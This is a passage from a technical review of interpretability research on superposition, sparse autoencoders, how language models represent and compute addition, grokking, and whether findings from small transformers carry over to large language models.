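| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

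When only one feature is active, its interference with the other is negative, so the ReLU removes the interference and the output is exactly right. When both are active, they partly cancel and both outputs are wrong.

Whether storing both features is worthwhile depends on how often they are active together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$, and its value when active is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Storing both gives an average loss of $p^2/3$. Storing only the first and always outputting the second's average value gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Storing both is therefore better when $p$ is below $4/7$, or about 0.57, and worse above it. At $p = 0.1$, storing both gives a loss of 0.003 and storing one gives 0.031, while at $p = 0.9$ the losses are 0.27 and 0.10.

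This threshold is lower when the second feature is less important. If errors in the second feature count only a tenth as much, storing both is better only when $p$ is below 16%, because the second feature brings less benefit but still interferes with the first.

The benefit of storing an extra feature is proportional to $p$ and the harm from interference is proportional to $p^2$, so superposition is always better when features are rare enough. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses this argument to show that a model with many rare, independent features can always do better than storing only $m$ of them.

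In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found another possible setting of the weights by solving the two-feature case without the bias. When both features are common and important, the best solution can give them nearly equal weights of about 0.71, so the model stores their sum and can't recover them separately.

### How the features are arranged

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions, and found three arrangements. When features were usually active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap positively and the ReLU alone can't remove the interference.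 The model learned a slightly negative bias, which pushes these small errors below zero.

They also trained larger models, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what share of a dimension each feature had. If column $i$ of $W$ is the vector $w_i$, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature $i$ itself. Two opposite features have half a dimension each. Three features in a triangle have 2/3 each, since each has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two and $1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$. The measured shares clustered at these values and at those for a tetrahedron (3/4), a pentagon (2/5) and a square antiprism (3/8), which is a twisted cube with eight corners. The models had divided their 30 dimensions into small groups, each with its own shape.

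Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model, and it seems to matter less in larger toy models. Guo and colleagues trained models with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time. They could predict the loss well by treating the overlaps between features as random noise, without any polygons. Narrow models stored some features and dropped the rest, although all the features were statistically identical. Above a critical width, the models stored every feature. This width grows roughly as $E \ln(n/E)$, where $n$ is the total number of features and $E$ is the average number active at a time, so it depends much more on $E$ than on $n$.

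### What the analogy assumes

The toy model rests on four assumptions, none of them quite true of a language model: features are rare and independent, researchers know what the features are, the network is trained to reproduce its input, and it stores features without computing anything from them.

The toy model is a good test for other methods because its features are known, while nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to check their method for splitting weights into rank-1 pieces, since the correct pieces are the columns of $W$.

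The geometry depends most on the assumption that features are independent. Suppose two features always appear together with the same value $x$. Storing them in opposite directions would be useless because they would always cancel. With $W = (0.71, 0.71)$, the model stores about $1.41x$ and outputs $x$ for both, with no error and without a ReLU. The interference helps here because half of each output comes from the other feature.

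In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with real words, even though these are only partly correlated. They trained the toy model to reproduce which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. When the model was narrow or trained with weight decay, words with related meanings clustered together, and "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The twelve months formed a circle. Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models, and the version with independent features doesn't explain them. Weight decay favours this solution because it needs smaller weights. The squared weights sum to about $m$, compared with about $n$ when each feature has its own direction of length 1.

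Elhage and colleagues had also tested correlated features, which their models stored at right angles where possible, side by side when there was less room, and as a single combined feature when there was less still. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish features that overlap for lack of room from those that overlap because they are related. A wider language model would therefore not necessarily avoid an overlap between two directions.

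### A toy model that seemed to compute in superposition

Storing features is easier than computing with them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storing features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, computing $k$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{k \log k}$ neurons. For these problems, the number of features can therefore grow no faster than roughly the square of the number of neurons.

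Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025, built a toy model that seemed to compute in superposition. It had 50 neurons and had to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 rare inputs between −1 and 1. A skip connection carrying the input around the neurons was supposed to supply the $x_i$, leaving the neurons to compute 100 ReLUs. Computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest would give a loss of 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the inputs alike.

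Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this success to the skip connection. It passed through a fixed random embedding whose directions were not quite perpendicular, so each input leaked slightly into the other outputs. The neurons therefore had to produce $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, where the matrix $M$ corrects the leaks. The network's advantage grew with the size of $M$ and vanished when $M$ was zero, even though one would expect the correction to make the task harder. To rule out the possibility that the leaks merely helped training find a good solution, they moved a trained network to the task without leaks, and its loss immediately rose to at least that of the simple solution.

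Low-rank factorisation suggests why the leaks helped. For positive inputs, the network has to reproduce the matrix $I + M$ using a product of rank 50. Without leaks, all 100 singular values equal 1, so the best product loses half of their total. Adding $M$ makes some singular values larger and others smaller, and the network can drop the 50 smallest. If the neurons are inactive for negative inputs, I estimate a loss of about 0.063, close to what the trained network achieved. The calculation is rough, but it doesn't rely on computation in superposition.

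The original evidence was that the network had a lower loss than one simple alternative and treated its inputs evenly. Both findings were correct, but another mechanism could also produce them. Retraining the network without the leaks in its skip connection was an easy way to check whether that mechanism was responsible.

A modified version of the task does seem to work. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalises large errors more. Errors of 1 and 0 on two features give almost the same squared loss as errors of 0.7 on both, but about twice the fourth-power loss. The network trained on the fourth power learned all 100 ReLUs about equally well, while the one trained on squared loss still computed half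 of them and ignored the rest.

This time they also worked out the mechanism. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the output weights identify the input from that combination. When they moved one input's activation values onto another's neurons, the second input's output was always the strongest. They rebuilt the network from its combinations and three numbers, and the loss was only 13% higher than the trained network's. Ignoring half the inputs gives a loss about 28 times higher. Language models train on cross-entropy, so we can't infer their behaviour directly from the failure with squared error or the success with the fourth power.

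### Looking for superposition in language models

The first evidence came from single neurons. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, as the toy model predicts when features outnumber neurons. The model also predicts more of these neurons where features are rarer. Elhage and colleagues thought this could explain why they are especially common in the first MLP layer, which may have to distinguish rare meanings of the same token. But they already knew about these neurons when they designed the toy model, so the match was only a weak test of it.

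Researchers look for the features themselves with sparse autoencoders, which run the toy model in reverse. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations from a language model, expands it into a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. Each entry has its own direction, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate the entry. This method has produced millions of directions from models with only thousands of dimensions, and many of these directions seem to have a clear meaning.

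That result is expected if language models use superposition, but a sparse autoencoder's training rewards sparse descriptions whether or not the model has sparse features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, versions with directions or activation patterns fixed at random scored almost as high on interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90). Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), found that autoencoders identical except for their random starts shared only about 30% of their features.

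I think superposition is still plausible despite these results, since a model could have many overlapping features that autoencoders fail to find. But the results make it hard to treat the features an autoencoder finds as the language model's own, or to estimate the amount of superposition by counting them.

When many vectors of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap can't be much less than $1/m$. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested whether this limit predicts how a toy model's loss changes with its width. In models that stored all their features, the loss came mostly from these overlaps, so doubling the width roughly halved it across a wide range of feature frequencies. When strong weight decay made the models drop the rarer features, the loss instead depended on how common the dropped features were.

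They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the rows of the matrix that turns the final vectors into token scores. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. They also fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to $1/m^{\alpha}$ and found $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, compared with the toy model's prediction of 1.

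The overlaps are weaker evidence than they look. The vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must overlap in a few thousand dimensions, and random vectors also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The measurement therefore fits both the toy model and an untrained matrix. Tokens are also only the most obvious features, and the matrix provides little evidence about how the layers before it represent more abstract ones.

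The exponent is better evidence, because the toy model predicts its value as well as the power law. The measured exponent is close to the predicted value of 1, but falls below it by about twice the stated uncertainty. Wider language models are usually deeper too, so some of the improvement may come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the contributions from width and depth might shrink at similar rates, which would make them hard to tell apart. Training models of several widths with the same number of layers would separate the two effects.

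## Carrying results from small transformers to large language models

Addition is a good test of whether results from small transformers carry over to language models, because researchers know roughly how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. It combines angles on several circles. The task is different for language models because ordinary sums don't wrap around, numbers are written in decimal notation, and the same number tokens also represent dates, prices and page numbers.

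### Circles in the number representations

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They split each layer's contribution to the answer scores into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and some very long waves also appeared.

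The short-period waves determine the last digit of the sum, and the long-period waves determine its approximate size. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98 and 118, because it depends only on the last digit. The other short-period waves also peak at all three numbers, so even together they can't distinguish 108 from 98. A long-period wave peaks near 108 but is too broad to distinguish it from 107. If the long-period waves place the answer between 104 and 112, 108 is the only number in that range with the right last digit.

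Removing the long waves from the MLPs' outputs cut accuracy to 36% and produced errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers' outputs cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing long waves from attention or short waves from the MLPs had little effect.

The circles came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the same sums, it had no strong short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when it started with frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model. This complicates the analogy, because a transformer trained only on modular addition develops circles, while these transformers trained only on ordinary addition did not. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer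 that adds multi-digit numbers handles each digit in a separate stream, so someone who had started from that toy model would have looked for a different solution in GPT-2-XL.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers below 100, these models are right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the vector for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix times the list

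$$a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A circle combined with a line makes a helix, hence the name "generalised helix". It has nine terms, while GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries.

One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run it on a sum, replace the vector for the first number, $a$, with the helix's version of a different number, and measure how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, the helix's version raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector for that number. The helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial in $a$ with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses periodic representations to add.

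Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into token scores. They call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. In small transformers, the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ at this step, so the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models.

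The two studies disagree about which layers do the computation. In GPT-2-XL, the attention layers mainly determine the last digit, while in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the computing and the attention heads mostly move information. Both descriptions could be right, since the models differ and only one had been fine-tuned.

The evidence for larger models of that period is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found that all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors on these sums were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. Short waves would explain this, but so would forgetting a carry in the method taught at school.

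### Many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the same models quite differently. It covers GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama 3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and matched 91% of the neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its rule, or passes information on to later layers.

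Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm, and they doubt that results from toy models of modular addition extend to general-purpose language models.

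Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron driven by a wave of period 2 in the first number responds to even numbers, so it would count as a rule in one study and as part of the helix in the other. A neuron driven by a long-period wave in the result responds to a range such as 150 to 180. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with sums of waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

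It is still unclear whether the rules add up to one procedure that works for every pair of numbers, and Llama 3-8B's errors don't resolve this. Nikankin and colleagues expected problems the model got wrong to have fewer matching neurons than those it got right, but they had slightly more. In total, those neurons promoted the right answer less strongly, which could also happen if the model were running a single algorithm with some noise.

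Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something like a lookup table when they traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One feature described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Covering every pair of last digits this way would take 55 features, whereas adding angles on a circle of period 10 handles all the pairs at once. Such a feature supplies only the last digit, so other parts of the model must supply the size of the answer, much as the long waves do in GPT-2-XL.

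The tracing method works on a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components trained to approximate the MLPs take their place (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The lookup tables could therefore partly reflect how those components divide up the computation, rather than how the MLPs do. Anthropic describes the method as showing only part of what happens inside the model.

| In small transformers that add modulo a prime | In language models |
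|---|---|
| Numbers usually lie on circles | They do in all the models that researchers examined for this |
| The frequencies are arbitrary and vary between runs | The periods are 2, 5, 10 and sometimes 100, which match decimal notation |
| Circles alone determine the answer | A line or long waves must also give the answer's approximate size |
| Attention brings the numbers together and MLPs combine them | True of GPT-J; attention does more in fine-tuned GPT-2-XL |
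| Researchers have not isolated the step that combines the angles | The same |
| One procedure covers all inputs | Disputed |

The table doesn't show how the circuit forms. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that its neurons took on their final rules gradually, with no sign that the rules replaced an earlier mechanism. But they started at step 23,000 because it was the first checkpoint where the model was good at arithmetic, and any sudden change probably happened earlier.

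### Grokking on synthetic facts

Even in small networks, grokking depends on the training settings. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand networks to judge whether the first three digits of a 30-digit binary string contain an odd number of ones. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised; with more, they grokked; with more still, they generalised straight away. In modular addition, their two-matrix network didn't generalise unless they wrote at least one of its matrices as a product of two matrices. They suggest that the largest models may be grokking many things at different speeds.

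Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, studied a task closer to what language models learn. They trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", along with some of the conclusions that follow, such as the year in which Barack's wife was born. The model had to give unseen conclusions without writing out the intermediate step. After about 14,000 steps, it fitted its training data but got at most 9% of the unseen conclusions right. It took about 50 times as many steps to reach near-perfect accuracy on them.

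The model already identified the intermediate person (Michelle) in its middle layers when it had only fitted the training data. During grokking, it learned to use that person to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues explain the change by circuit efficiency, since chaining facts requires less storage than memorising every conclusion. With 2,000 entities, there were 40,000 basic facts, and the training data contained about 274,000 conclusions. Memorising everything means storing about 314,000 items, while chaining requires at most two copies of the basic facts, or 80,000 items.

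This explanation implies that the ratio of conclusions to basic facts should matter more than the amount of data, and the experiments support this. At the highest ratio, 18 to 1, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities without changing the ratio did not affect the delay. Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to theories based on a critical dataset size. Modular addition experiments can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of dataset size, because with a fixed modulus, a larger training set also contains more sums for each number. The distinction matters for language models because knowing only the size of the training corpus would be little help in predicting whether to expect grokking.

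Grokking also didn't teach the model to chain facts that had appeared only on their own in training, even after two million steps. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, but the upper layers store only facts that some training example used as a second step. When the task was to compare two people's ages, the model did generalise to facts it had seen only on their own, because it looks up both ages in the lower layers.

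Each training step used 512 examples, so the model had trained on its data about 23 times when it fitted the training set, and over a thousand times by the end of grokking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting differs from practice, and this repetition is one of the largest differences.

### Training on each text about once

Language models usually train on each text only about once. When every text is new, training loss can't fall well before test loss does, so grokking in the strict sense can't occur. But facts recur across texts. Even if each web page appears only once in the training data, a well-known person's year of birth may appear there thousands of times in different wordings. A model could therefore memorise some facts long before it learns to combine them.

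To study this, researchers have to redefine grokking. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many separate MLPs ("experts") and sends each token through only a few. Li and colleagues count a training text as memorised once its loss is low and stays close to its final value. They measure generalisation by accuracy on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, after briefly fine-tuning the model to follow instructions.

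They grouped training texts by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then paired the groups by similarity of content. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy rose well after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. They call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different data.

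These results don't establish grokking in the original sense. A text can count as memorised before the model has seen it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalisation. The rise in accuracy within each group results partly from their method, since they selected questions that the model eventually answered consistently and grouped them by when this happened. They also focused on texts memorised early, which leaves more time for a delay to appear. Finally, the two curves measure different skills, predicting mathematical web pages and answering mathematics questions, and one can take longer to learn than the other.

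Li and colleagues' measurements of the model's internals are more useful. After the loss on a set of texts had levelled off, the choices of experts for different texts became more alike and changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, these two measures don't require knowledge of the final circuit. Both correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value. But the correlations were calculated from at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun to rise steadily, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated.

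A cleaner experiment would put Wang and colleagues' made-up facts into ordinary pretraining text, each in many wordings, and leave out some of the conclusions that follow from them. Researchers would then know what the model had seen and could compare its accuracy on the conclusions included with its accuracy on those left out.

### Which properties should recur

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers lack principles for deciding when a finding about one model should hold for another. Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond: what they do, when they develop during training, where they are in the network, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space or activation space they occupy. A result can carry over in only some of these respects.

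Trott measured attention to the previous token in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds of each. At every size, at least one head began to attend strongly to the previous token at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, this attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The location of the heads was much less consistent, and in the smallest model the strongest ones appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

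The consistent timing is encouraging for toy models of learning, but these models share a design and training data, so the agreement doesn't show that a model trained differently would develop these heads at the same point. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for induction heads depends on batch size and context size, which suggests that such a model might develop them at a different point. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. He describes the case as a lower bound on how hard the problem is. If findings didn't carry over between seeds of the same model, they would be unlikely to carry over from a small transformer to a language model.

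Researchers can also test for a match directly. On the name-completion task, Sun and Toneva found that Pythia-160M could stand in for Pythia-2.8B, a model about 17 times larger. On their scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families they studied, but 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2. However, these models were all trained on text. Nobody seems to have used the test to compare a small transformer trained only on addition with a language model doing the same sums.

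Pearce and colleagues propose training simpler models, using them to explain obscure parts of larger ones, and repeating the process. This worked on a small scale when a hand-built solution with 20 parameters helped them recognise the same algorithm in a network with 3,216. The helix is a more impressive success, because Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea of circular representations from small transformers and found that language models use them.

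The opposing view is that a small, clean task produces a clean circuit. A transformer that only adds modulo 113 can devote all its weights to that operation, while a language model has to use its weights for many tasks. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that when small transformers that already had an addition circuit also learned subtraction, some features that had specialised in addition came to serve both operations. In Llama 3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that only about 45% of the neurons important for one arithmetic operation were unique to it.

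Both views fit the evidence from addition. Small transformers were a good guide to how language models represent numbers, but a poor one to which periods they use and how many separate rules they apply. Barez and colleagues still listed generalisability among the field's open problems in late 2026. Researchers could make progress by adding tasks to a small transformer a few at a time, from modular addition to ordinary text, and recording when the circles, the single procedure and the sudden drop in loss each disappear.
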